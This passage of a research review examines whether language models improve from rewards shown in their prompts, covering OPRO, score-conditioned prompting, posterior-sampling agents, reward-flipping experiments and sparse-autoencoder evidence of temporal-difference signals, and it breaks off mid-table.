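This method was the only one that learned good policies on all six tasks, over four runs per task. It beat Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here kept a separate estimate for every situation and action. It also beat a method that replaced the model with a search for the most recent identical situation. Neither has information about situations it has not encountered, so the model probably helped by generalizing from similar ones.

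Brooks and colleagues also tested a version without the maximizing step, in which the model saw only successful past attempts and chose the next action itself. It did worse, most clearly in mini invaders, where it had seen only one or two successes by the end. The full method first learned to shoot one alien, then built on that to shoot both. The comparison is not clean, however, because the simpler version also needed a threshold for success and acted at random until it had three successes. Its program still did some of the selecting by removing failures from the prompt.

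Besides adding and comparing, the full method's program balanced the examples so that rare rewards and endings appeared as often as common ones, since the model would otherwise nearly always predict that the attempt continues. It also supplied hints, such as whether the current position equals the goal. Without the balancing or the hints, the method still worked on several of the six tasks, but not all.

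Only the largest Codex model learned consistently. A smaller Codex and three other models with 6 to 30 billion parameters learned nothing beyond the simple chain. The models' training data also differed, so size may not be the only reason. The paper calls the successful model code-davinci-001 in one place and code-davinci-002 in another, so it is unclear how much tuning it had.

### Asking for a higher score

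In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) prompt a model with a list of past attempts ordered from worst to best, each starting with its score. The prompt ends with a new line that starts with a higher score, and the model continues from there. The method involves no simulation or comparison of actions, and the prompt contains no instruction to maximize anything.

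One of their tasks is CartPole, in which a player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The score is the number of steps before the pole falls, up to 200. A prompt looks like this, with made-up numbers:

```
41: 48 52, 2, 48 47, 1, …
66: 51 49, 1, 51 54, 2, …
83: 47 51, 2, 47 46,
```

The first line records an attempt that lasted 41 steps. The pole's angle was 48 and its velocity 52, both rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The player pushed right (2), the velocity fell to 47, and the player pushed left (1). The last line is the attempt now under way, and its score of 83 is a target that no attempt has reached yet. The model has to write the next action, 1 or 2, as it might appear in an attempt that lasts 83 steps. When the pole falls, the program replaces 83 with the true score and moves the line to its place in the list.

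After 100 random attempts, the scores of several OpenAI models rose on average over the next 100. The strongest model, text-davinci-003, learned to keep the pole up by pushing back and forth. The symbols used for actions again affected the models' choices. The models tended to choose 0 by default when it stood for an action, so the researchers used 1 and 2.

One robot task was to move a marker to a cup. The prompt gave text-davinci-003 four paths that stopped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way there, with scores of roughly 70 to 90, and asked for a path that would score 100. The model could, to some extent, produce a path that scored above 90. Its performance depended on whether the paths were sorted, shuffled or shown without scores, and a clear progression was crucial. But the researchers had made all four paths by cutting short a single perfect one, so the model only had to continue in the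 same direction. This is closer to extrapolating a line than to searching for a solution.

In the grid task, the player starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid with a goal at a random position, and after 20 moves it scores 100 minus 10 times its distance from the goal. The prompt began with 20 random attempts that scored from 6 to 78, and the models could not improve on these immediately. Over 50 further attempts, in which it was prompted for up to 20 points more than the best score so far, text-davinci-003 consistently found the goal. Weaker models, from text-ada-001 to text-davinci-001, sometimes just repeated the poor attempts in their prompts. This looks like the copying that Schmied and colleagues later measured in small Gemma models.

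The grid result is the highest score in 50 attempts, and the highest score tends to rise with more attempts even when the player learns nothing. On average, the best of 50 random attempts is better than about 98% of random attempts. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore compared the models with random play.

In this design, the program keeps the best attempts and sets how much higher a reward to request. The model infers what behavior corresponds to a higher reward, and experiments that alter the rewards can test whether it uses them to make that inference.

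### Learning from a list of scored solutions

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OPRO, a method that states the goal to the model in words. The prompt contains a description of the problem and the 20 best solutions so far, with the best one last, and asks for a new solution with a better score. At each step, the program asks eight times, scores the answers and updates the list.

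They first tried it on linear regression, which means finding the slope w and intercept b of the line that best fits a set of points. The model received only pairs of w and b with their errors, not the points or the formula. The search started from five random pairs, with both numbers between 10 and 20.

| True w and b | text-bison | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 14 | 40 | 36 | 17 |
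| 3 and 5 | 56 | 40 | 33 |
| 25 and 23 | 104 | 79 | 44 |
| 2 and 30 | 126 | 126 | 99 |
| 36 and −1 | 174 | 142 | 116 |

The table gives the average number of different pairs each model tried before it found the best one. The starting region alone contains 121 pairs of whole numbers, so GPT-4 clearly did better than trying every pair. For example, when the error fell from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models to try (8, 4) next. But the problem is easy for a conventional method, because the error is a quadratic function of w and b with only six coefficients, and six well-chosen tries are enough to calculate the minimum's location. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeats the test with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and concludes that the ability weakens in smaller models.

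Yang and colleagues also describe how the models got stuck. They sometimes made up a pair's error instead of waiting for the program to calculate it, or repeated an old pair while calling it new. They also had trouble when w and b had to change together. On a curved function with its minimum of 0 at (20, 400), they often jumped to (0, 0), where the value is 400, and stayed near there. Moving from there to (5, 5) raises the value to 625, whereas moving to (5, 25) lowers it to 225. To make progress, the model would have had to increase the second number with the square of the first.

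The next test was to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. The table shows how much longer the routes were than the shortest possible one, averaged over five problems of each size. The last two columns show results for two simple rules. One always goes to the nearest unvisited point, and the other builds a route by inserting distant points first.

| Points | text-bison | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Nearest point | Farthest insertion |
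|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 4.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 9.4% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 30.4% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 16.0% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 219.8% | 133.0% | 11.0% | 19.7% | 9.8% |

With ten points, GPT-4 needed fewer than 80 routes on average to find the shortest one. With 50 points, no model found the shortest route, and the two weaker models' routes were more than twice the optimal length. Even the successes are hard to attribute to learning from the lengths of earlier routes, because the prompt also lists the points' coordinates, and a model could find a short route by linking nearby points.

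### Writing better prompts

OPRO was mainly used to write instructions for another language model. The optimizer model writes a phrase, the program adds it to each of about 260 grade-school math problems, and the score is the share that the other model answers correctly. On the 1,319 test problems, the base model PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with the well-known phrase "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no phrase.

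| Optimizer | Accuracy with its best phrase |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, tuned to follow instructions | 80.2% |
| PaLM 2-L, base model | 79.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.5% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% |

The base model did practically as well as its tuned version. The 0.3-point difference is about four problems, which could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues gave the base model a different prompt, a list of phrases each preceded by a precision score, which suits a model that continues text. It started from an empty phrase and "The answer is", which both scored about 33% on the training problems. By step 13 it had found "Let's do it:", which scored 75.1%. On two other tasks where PaLM 2-L answered the questions, recommending movies and recognizing humorous edits of names, the base model's best phrases scored 2.4 and 4.4 points lower than the tuned model's.

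These results are important for understanding what text prediction alone can produce. But they also depend heavily on the program, which scores many phrases and keeps the best. A full run has 200 steps of eight phrases, so it can score up to 1,600 phrases, and the table gives only the one with the highest test accuracy. Small changes in wording also have large and unpredictable effects. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but a phrase that combined it with "step by step" scored 49.4%, lower than either phrase alone. When scores vary this much, trying many phrases and keeping the best brings a large gain even if the model learns nothing from earlier results.

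To test whether feedback helped, Yang and colleagues had the tuned model write 50 phrases at once without it. None beat the starting phrase, which scored 60.8% on the test problems. With feedback, the same model needed at most six steps, or 48 phrases, to find "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. So seeing the results of earlier attempts helped it write better phrases.

They also varied the prompt while using the base model as the optimizer. The model did better when the list showed the scores than when it showed only the phrases in order from worst to best. Putting the best phrase last worked better than putting it first or using a random order, perhaps because models tend to imitate the end of their prompt. Temperature also mattered, since at 0 or 0.5 the model often wrote the same phrase for tens of steps, and at 1.5 or 2 it tended to ignore the list.

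Order can matter even more in other problems. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026), Huang and colleagues found that models shifted between almost uniform sampling and greedy collapse when the order of the prompt changed.

### An exploration algorithm built from model calls

None of these designs makes the model keep track of what it does not know. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* adds this by extending Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. The algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, uses three separate model calls:

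1. One call reads a written summary of what is known and uncertain about the task, and invents one complete hypothesis that fits it.
2. Another call chooses actions as if that hypothesis were true.
3. After the attempt, a third call reads what happened and rewrites the summary.

The program only passes text between the calls, and none of the prompts encourages exploration. Exploration happens because each attempt tests a hypothesis that might be wrong.

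The researchers compared posterior sampling with simpler designs. One gives a single model the record of all past attempts and asks it to act. Another, Reflexion, has a second model write advice after each attempt. The main tests used GPT-4o. In one, the player had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits and learned after each attempt whether each digit was correct, in the wrong place or absent. Another was the word game Wordle, with six attempts and target words of five different letters. Posterior sampling had the lowest regret in both. In Wordle, the best simpler design did not beat posterior sampling with GPT-4o by a significant margin even when it used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reflexion's early advice was mostly to try untested letters or digits, with no plan for doing so.

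In-context policy iteration failed in both games. It can improve only after it has received a reward, and these games give no reward until the whole answer is right. While every predicted reward is zero, all actions tie and the program picks one at random.

Posterior sampling also had trouble when a task involved chance. In RiverSwim, a player can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim upstream for a reward of 1, but each upstream stroke succeeds only 35% of the time. On a river with three positions, GPT-4o kept losing reward at a nearly constant rate because it misread probabilities in the hypothesis and failed to plan ahead. With the reasoning model o1-mini, posterior sampling lost as little reward as the standard version of the algorithm, which uses no language model. Switching to o1-mini made the single model with the full record perform worse. On a river with four positions,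 posterior sampling failed even with o1-mini.

Posterior sampling also depends on the quality of the first summary. In a customer-service task, the player had 20 turns to diagnose a faulty product by asking questions or suggesting fixes. When GPT-4o wrote its own list of possible causes, the true one was sometimes missing, and the simpler designs did about as well as posterior sampling. When the researchers ensured that the list included the true cause, posterior sampling far outperformed them.

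On the five-armed button bandit described earlier, posterior sampling had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only when the call that generates hypotheses ran at a temperature of 1.2. At temperatures of 1 or below, posterior sampling often favored the arm with the most successes. The model could keep the counts, but its hypotheses varied too little to produce much exploration.

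A further test shows how much the exploration depends on the algorithm. In a bandit with 11 arms, one arm is never the best, but its reward reveals which arm is. Posterior sampling, like Thompson sampling, skips arms it has ruled out as the best, so it could not use this arm to find the best one. In another algorithm, the model estimates how much reward each action would give up and how much it would reveal, and the program calculates the best tradeoff. This version tried the informative arm immediately and chose correctly from then on.

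### Direct prompting in 2026

*Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, 2026) tests the plain loop again with newer models and no algorithm around them. It asks three Anthropic models to find the maximum of standard test functions in 120 tries, and compares them with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results and uses its uncertainty to decide where to look next. The strongest model, Opus 5, came closer to the maximum than Bayesian optimization on most of ten tasks. It did best when it could see its own earlier reasoning as well as the scores.

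Part of this success came from Opus 5 recognizing the functions. The ten tasks were five well-known functions, each in a plain version and a disguised one, for which the researchers swapped, flipped and stretched the inputs and rescaled the outputs. Bayesian optimization did equally well on both versions, but Opus 5 did worse on the disguised ones, especially those with more inputs. On two of the plain functions it found the exact maximum, which suggests that it remembered where the maximum was. It sometimes recognized simple functions even when they were disguised.

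A model's knowledge helps when it fits the problem. On 23 tasks of designing molecules with given properties, Opus 5 had only 210 tries. Its ten best molecules scored 0.596 on average, about the same as the 0.590 of GenMol, a model trained specifically on molecules. The best method, ExLLM, reached 0.738 and also uses a language model, but with much more programmed support.

Redko and colleagues tested how well models improve solutions when they have little knowledge to draw on. They gave three open models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 50 tries at minimizing functions they were told nothing about. They compared the models with CMA-ES, a classical method that samples points from a cloud, then moves and reshapes it toward the better ones. The numbers are averages over the three models.

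| Problems | Model better | CMA-ES better | Space searched by model | Space searched by CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 functions with many minima | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 based on physical systems | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 benchmark functions, two inputs | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 benchmark functions, five inputs | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The models usually moved in a fairly straight line toward lower values. This works well when there are many good minima and almost any direction leads to one, but poorly when the best point is isolated. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models ten random points and asked for the next one. The models always chose a point near the best so far, even when told to act as Bayesian optimizers. Models show the same greedy behavior in bandits, but here they had infinitely many options.

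Classical methods can also do better on practical problems. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) reports that Ferreira and colleagues found CMA-ES and another classical method better than directly prompted models at tuning a language model. More exploration does not always help. Redko and colleagues put their models inside a tree search that forced them to spread out. The search covered nearly the whole space, but it usually did worse than the model alone on the functions with many minima.

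### How much of the maximizing the model does

| Design | What the model does | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| In-context policy iteration | Predicts outcomes and imitates recent play | Selects examples, adds up rewards, takes the best action |
| General Pattern Machines | Continues an attempt labeled with a high score | Sorts and keeps the best attempts, sets the score to ask for |
| OPRO | Writes new solutions from scored ones | Scores them and keeps the best 20 |
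| Posterior sampling | Invents a hypothesis, acts on it, updates the summary | Runs the three calls in a fixed order |
| Direct prompting, as in Hu and colleagues | Decides where to search next | Scores each try and reports the results |

In-context policy iteration is the clearest case of a program doing the maximizing. The program uses the model's predictions to choose the action with the highest predicted total reward, so the method doesn't require the model itself to favor larger rewards. If the program chose the action with the lowest total, the same predictions would drive the reward down.

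In the General Pattern Machines experiments, the model chooses the actions, but the program sets the target score. If the program set a low target, a model that had learned the pattern should produce a poor attempt. Matching a target score would be a useful ability, but it is different from a tendency to seek reward.

OPRO leaves more to the model, because the prompt tells it to improve on earlier attempts but not how. The comparison with 50 phrases written at once is good evidence that feedback guided the tuned PaLM 2-L. Yang and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the base model. The base model did better when it saw scores, which is some evidence that it used them, but the program's selection could still account for a good deal of its 79.9%.

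With posterior sampling, the model chooses the best action, but only for a hypothesis it has been given. The fixed order of the calls makes it test new possibilities.

Opus 5 did most of the maximizing itself, since the program only evaluated its attempts and reported the scores. Its results show that a tuned model from 2026 can improve a solution over many attempts without an outside algorithm. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from search, because the model did best on functions it could recognize and on molecules, where it could use its knowledge of chemistry.

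## Does the reward itself drive the improvement?

A prompt that lists past attempts with their rewards can help a model in two ways. The model can use the rewards to decide which attempts to build on, or it can take useful material from the attempts without using the rewards. In a button task with meaningless names, only the first is possible, because a list of button presses without rewards contains no information about which button is best. But a past attempt at writing a program contains code that may be useful whatever score the program got, so a model could improve over many attempts without using the scores.

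### Changing the rewards and keeping the attempts

Researchers can separate these explanations by showing a model the same attempts with different rewards. Suppose three earlier programs passed 90%, 50% and 10% of the tests for a problem:

| Rewards in the prompt | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Flipped | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Random | 50% | 10% | 50% |
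| None | – | – | – |

A model that builds on the attempts with the highest rewards should do best with true rewards and worst with flipped ones, which lead it to build on program C. A model that imitates whatever is in its prompt should do about equally well in all four cases.

Researchers can run the test with a history that grows with each attempt or with one fixed in advance. When the history grows, wrong rewards can also change what the model tries later, so the histories soon differ in more than their rewards. Fixing the history ensures that only the rewards differ, but the model then cannot improve step by step.

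The program that writes the prompt can also use the reward to sort the attempts or delete the failures, as in some of the optimization loops described earlier. The reward can then drive the improvement even if the model doesn't use it.

### Right-or-wrong feedback on new questions

Rewards made a large difference in classification experiments from 2024, revised in 2025. In each round, the model reads a new message, such as a bank customer's "It declined my transfer", and names its category, here "declined transfer". It is then told whether it was right, but never the correct answer if it was wrong. The prompt does not list the categories, so the model has to find them by guessing. The five datasets have between 6 and 150 categories.

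The researchers compared three ways of building the prompt. The first keeps every past message, answer and piece of feedback. The second keeps only the right answers and raises the temperature to 2, which makes the guesses more varied. The third also keeps only the right answers, but draws a new random sample of about a tenth of them for each message. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in percent.

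| Dataset | Categories | Before any feedback | All attempts | Right answers only | Random tenth of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 6.2 | 17.4 | 57.2 | 72.2 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| NLU | 68 | 20.8 | 23.0 | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| TREC | 6 | 44.0 | 29.2 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 14.4 | 1.4 | 53.6 | 70.4 |

When the prompt included all attempts, the model did not learn reliably, and on three datasets its accuracy ended lower than it started. Removing the failed attempts fixed this. Every remaining example then had the same positive feedback, so the model had no rewards to compare. It only had to learn from correct examples, which the program had selected using the reward.

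The researchers changed the feedback given to Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the model also uses the feedback itself. The table gives the model's final accuracy in percent.

| Contents of the prompt | Banking77, whole history | Banking77, random tenth | CLINC150, whole history | CLINC150, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting accuracy) | 15 | 17 | 9 | 25 |
| Right answers only | 65 | 66 | 84 | 81 |
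| All answers, true feedback | 18 | 46 | 17 | 58 |
| All answers, inverted feedback | 10 | 28 | 10 | 45 |
| All answers, no feedback | 3 | 31 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong answers only | 6 | 21 | 8 | 21 |

With the whole history in the prompt, the model showed no real improvement when the feedback was removed or inverted. With random selections, results were 15 to 19 points higher with true feedback than with none, so the model made some use of it. Letting the program delete the wrong answers added another 20 to 23 points. The model therefore used the feedback less effectively than a simple filter did.

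On CLINC150, inverted feedback led to better results than no feedback, although it should do worse for a model that treats it as correct. With random selections, accuracy rose by 11 to 20 points even when the feedback was missing or inverted. Examples of typical messages paired with plausible category names probably help whether or not the pairs are right.

The researchers removed that source of help by replacing each category name with an arbitrary number. Learning became harder but did not stop. With random selections of right answers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 12% to 89% on TREC, which has 6 categories, but only from 1% to 13% on CLINC150, which has 150. Without feedback, accuracy did not improve. This is good evidence that the model and the program together learned from the reward, because nothing else in the prompt could show which number belonged to which kind of message.

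Model size mattered too. All the Qwen2.5 models tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, improved with random selections, but on Banking77 the smallest ended at 36% and the largest at 79%.

### A prompt that asks for a higher reward

ICRL prompting, a method from 2025, relies more on the model. The prompt contains all earlier answers to one problem, good and bad, each with a numerical reward. It ends with an instruction either to give an answer completely different from all the earlier ones or to give one that earns a higher reward. In the "preset" version the two instructions alternate, and in the "autonomous" version the model chooses between them.

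The researchers compared this with other methods that use about the same number of attempts. Best-of-N makes independent attempts and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own answer and rewrites it. Reflexion, described earlier, adds written advice after each attempt.

| Method | Game of 24, puzzles solved | ScienceWorld, best score |
|---|---|---|
| ICRL prompting, preset | 90% | 88 |
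| ICRL prompting, autonomous | 84% | 87 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts to combine four numbers into 24 with basic arithmetic. It also supplied its own rewards by estimating after each step how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24, so the rewards contained no information from outside the model. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments with a top score of 100, the game gave GPT-4.1 mini its rewards.

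Both columns count the best result over all attempts, so a method can do well by varying its attempts more. To check whether variety was enough, the researchers tested a version that only asked for different answers and showed no rewards, and it did much worse than the full method. A version that showed the rewards and always asked for higher ones did as well as the full method. Setting all rewards to zero lowered performance.

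These comparisons suggest that the rewards helped, but they do not cleanly isolate the effect. The version without rewards also had a different instruction. A row of zeros indicates that every attempt failed, which may change the model's behavior in a way that leaving out the rewards would not. None of the comparisons used flipped or random rewards.

In another of their tests, it would be harder for the model to improve without the reward. GPT-4.1 mini had to reproduce the abstract of a research paper from its title alone. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could not have remembered the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Reflexion scored 0.46 and ICRL prompting reached 0.59 after 200 attempts. The scores may well have guided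 the model toward the right words. However, recall does not penalize extra words, so longer abstracts would also tend to score higher. A run with random scores would have shown how much of the gain came from length alone.

ICRL prompting had a smaller advantage on contest mathematics when Qwen3-32B used its reasoning mode. ICRL prompting and Reflexion both solved 60% of the problems from one contest. On another, ICRL prompting solved 80% and Self-Refine solved 83%.

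### When wrong rewards work almost as well

*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the reward, and it found only a small effect. The experiments used ScienceWorld and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. Qwen-3.5-9B worked on 40 tasks from each set, making 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. Each programming prompt contained up to ten past attempts, picked at random.

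The model clearly did better with a history containing true rewards than with no history. It also did better than with no history when the rewards were flipped, random or missing. On the programming problems, flipped rewards gave slightly lower scores than true ones, but these were still closer to the scores with true rewards than to the scores with no history. Scores with random or missing rewards did not clearly differ from those with true rewards.

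The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, true rewards raised the final pass rate by 3.7 percentage points over no rewards (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). On MBPP+, true rewards raised it by 2.8 points over random rewards (95% confidence interval −4.2 to 9.8). Kwon and colleagues describe the conditions as indistinguishable and do not claim to have proved there is no effect. They report no such test for flipped rewards, which should lower the pass rate most if the model follows rewards.

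They then fixed the history at five attempts per problem and tested six models on 60 programming problems each, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. They called a pair reward-sensitive if true rewards worked better than no history, random rewards and flipped rewards. They called it reward-agnostic if true rewards worked better than no history but no better than at least one of the two kinds of wrong reward.

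| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Only 14 pairs are sensitive, but the rule makes that number hard to interpret as evidence against the reward. The 213 pairs without improvement cannot show what causes improvement. If the rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards should beat both kinds of wrong reward by luck in at least a third of the other 147 pairs, or about 49. The actual number is far lower, so ties are probably common. A tie is likely whenever a history makes a problem so easy that the model solves it every time. The rule counts such ties as reward-agnostic, although true rewards had no room to do better.

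Luck can also inflate the count of reward-sensitive tasks. When attempts accumulated, about half of the improved MBPP+ tasks were reward-sensitive. That is more than the one-third expected by chance, but each score was an average over only three runs.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the reward matters more in some forms. On ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with four verbal grades from "failure" to "success". Flipping these grades hurt performance, though flipping the numbers had not. On the programming problems, the model did better when the program showed it the highest-scoring attempts rather than the lowest-scoring ones. As in the classification experiments, part of the benefit came from the program selecting which attempts to show.

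### Copying earlier attempts

If rewards have little effect, most of the improvement must come from the attempts themselves. Kwon and colleagues tested this by measuring how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced one of the ten attempts in its prompt. They generated 500 answers per condition and compared the structure of the programs, so differences in spacing did not matter.

Without history, 16.3% of the answers happened to match one of the ten attempts. Showing the attempts without rewards raised this share to 34.3%. Setting every reward to zero lowered it only to about 27%, and an instruction to try "a meaningfully different direction" left it at about 30%. This is a serious weakness for exploration, because a model should use a record of failures to avoid repeating them.

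The next table shows how often the model reproduced the worst and the best attempt in particular.

| Condition | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| That attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, that attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| True rewards, five extra copies of that attempt | 3.5% | 22.8% |
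| True rewards, short written reasoning first | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Without rewards, the model copied the worst attempt more often than the best. True rewards reversed that order, as expected if the model seeks reward. But the differences are only about one percentage point, and an appendix to the paper gives different figures for flipped rewards, 3.6% and 2.4%.

Kwon and colleagues estimate that the reward has about 14% as much influence as the presence of the attempt. They used a finer measure, the average change in the log-probability of each token in an attempt when that attempt is added to the prompt. For the worst attempt, the change was 0.416 when the prompt contained no rewards and 0.474 when rewards were included but that attempt's reward was flipped. The difference of 0.058 is 14% of 0.416.

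Other comparisons from the same data make the reward look more important. The worst attempt's value was 0.360 with its true reward, and flipping the reward shifted it by 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. Showing the best attempt raised its copying rate by 0.7 points, and adding the true rewards raised it by another 1.2 points, so the reward had the larger effect on copying.

Kwon and colleagues also conclude that position matters more than reward, because moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its copying rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. But moving the worst attempt there had little effect, as did adding five copies of it. The model therefore seems to copy a prominent attempt mainly when it is good. It could identify good attempts by their rewards or by the code itself. Placing a good attempt last with a bad reward would help separate these explanations.

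Written reasoning also made the model more selective. It copied the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst, but here too it may have based its choice on the code rather than the reward.

### Scrambled attempts

Kwon and colleagues also tested corrupted past attempts on MBPP+. Programs with reordered lines, mixed lines or an inserted error helped about as much as intact ones. The average score was between 0.24 and 0.25 in each case, but fell to 0.12 when the attempts came from a different problem. They conclude that the model relies on the surface form of past attempts rather than their meaning.

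The results don't require a conclusion that strong. A program with its lines in the wrong order still contains most of the right lines, and a model that understands code could pick out the useful ones. The ScienceWorld results are even harder to interpret. The model scored −42.2 on average with its own history and −43.0 with attempts at a different task. If the intact history was hardly better than an unrelated one, it is not surprising that scrambling it did no harm.

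### The parallel with labels in examples

Kwon and colleagues compare their result with an older finding about in-context learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 worked examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The examples still showed the models what the inputs looked like, which labels existed and how to format an answer. Because the models had already learned in training that a glowing review is positive, they could do the task without correct labels.

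On this view, a reward in a list of attempts is like a label in a list of examples, and the model can mostly do without it if it already knows how to do the task. The classification experiments fit this well. Without feedback, the model kept some of its gain when the category names were meaningful, but none when they were arbitrary numbers whose meanings it could not know from its training.

But labels sometimes matter more. Min and colleagues note later work showing that reversed labels substantially lower accuracy, and larger models are more likely to follow them. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the examples but scored the answers against the true labels. Small models mostly ignored the reversal. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the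 50% expected from guessing, so the model had mostly adopted the reversed labels.

More recent evidence on small models is consistent with this. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the models' answers matched reversed labels only about half the time on two sentiment tasks, which is what guessing would produce.

Kwon and colleagues' result may therefore not hold for very large models, which they did not test. Their open models have 4 to 9 billion parameters, their commercial ones are mid-range, and most of their detailed experiments used only the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. A larger model might do worse because it follows flipped rewards, which would be better evidence of reward-seeking than any gain from true rewards.

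### Why the experiments disagree

No experiment has varied the tasks and methods one at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is an interpretation. The results probably differ because some tasks reveal more than others about an attempt without a reward. A program can contain a visible mistake, and a ScienceWorld transcript includes replies such as "No known action matches that input". In these tasks, the reward often repeats what the model could work out from the attempt. But without a reward, a model can't tell whether an arbitrary number is the right label for a bank customer's message, or whether it pressed the right button. GPT-4's one successful prompt in the button task is therefore evidence that a model can use rewards when it has no other guide. When other clues are available, models may rely on those, as some did with misleading arm names.

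The tasks also differ in how the model can use earlier attempts. In the programming experiments, the model faces the same problem each time, so even a mediocre attempt is a useful draft. In classification, every message is new, so an earlier answer helps only if the model learns which messages belong together. The model learns a false pairing from a wrong answer in the prompt, which would explain why deleting failures helped so much in classification.

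The two sets of ScienceWorld results conflict more directly, because setting the rewards to zero hurt GPT-4.1 mini's performance, while random or missing rewards made no clear difference to Qwen-3.5-9B's. The experiments differed in the form of the reward as well as the model. GPT-4.1 mini received a reward after each action, such as 66 points for focusing on the right substance, which shows which step to repeat. Qwen received only the total for each attempt and had to choose its next action without writing an explanation. Its prompt included an instruction to imitate attempts with high totals, so a missing instruction cannot explain the result. The programming prompts gave the test scores but no instruction to use them or improve on them.

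Kwon and colleagues conclude that improvement from a list of attempts and rewards is a form of in-context learning and should not be called reinforcement learning. The small effect of the rewards supports the first claim better than the second, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce improvement without accurate rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that some models improve even when their weights are updated using random rewards. Two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical answers with identical random rewards also ended up with different results. Improvement under random rewards therefore does not show which kind of process produced it, only that the improvement did not depend on the rewards being correct. A model that improves in this way is not maximizing reward.

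## What happens inside a model that learns from rewards in its prompt?

It is hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it uses the rewards in its prompt or just copies useful parts of earlier attempts. Researchers can look inside the network for quantities that a learning rule would need, alter them, and see whether the model's choices change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) found signals that resemble the errors many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) found a pattern of activity that makes a model less certain about its choices.

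### Temporal-difference errors

Q-learning keeps a value for every action in every situation, which is its estimate of the total reward to come. After each action, it calculates a temporal-difference error, or TD error:

TD error = reward received + γ × value of the best next action − value expected

The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count slightly less. The algorithm then corrects the old value by a small fraction of the error.

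Suppose a player values going left at 4 points. Going left earns nothing, but it leads to a place where the best action is worth 9. With γ at 0.99, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 4 = 4.91. If the algorithm adjusts the value of going left by a tenth of the error, it rises to 4.49. The player learns about its first move even though that move earned no reward. With γ at 0, the algorithm would count only immediate rewards and never learn which first move is better.

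### Looking for the errors in Llama

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each outputs 8,192 numbers per token. Each number usually helps to represent many things. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders, like the one Pan and colleagues used, to rebuild the numbers from features that ideally each stand for one thing. They also ran Q-learning on the same histories and looked for features whose activity rose and fell with the algorithm's TD errors.

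They used three tasks:

| Task | What Llama does | Best correlation with TD error | Effect of switching the features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Step | Makes two choices per episode to earn points | 0.58 | Fewer points, choices less like Q-learning's |
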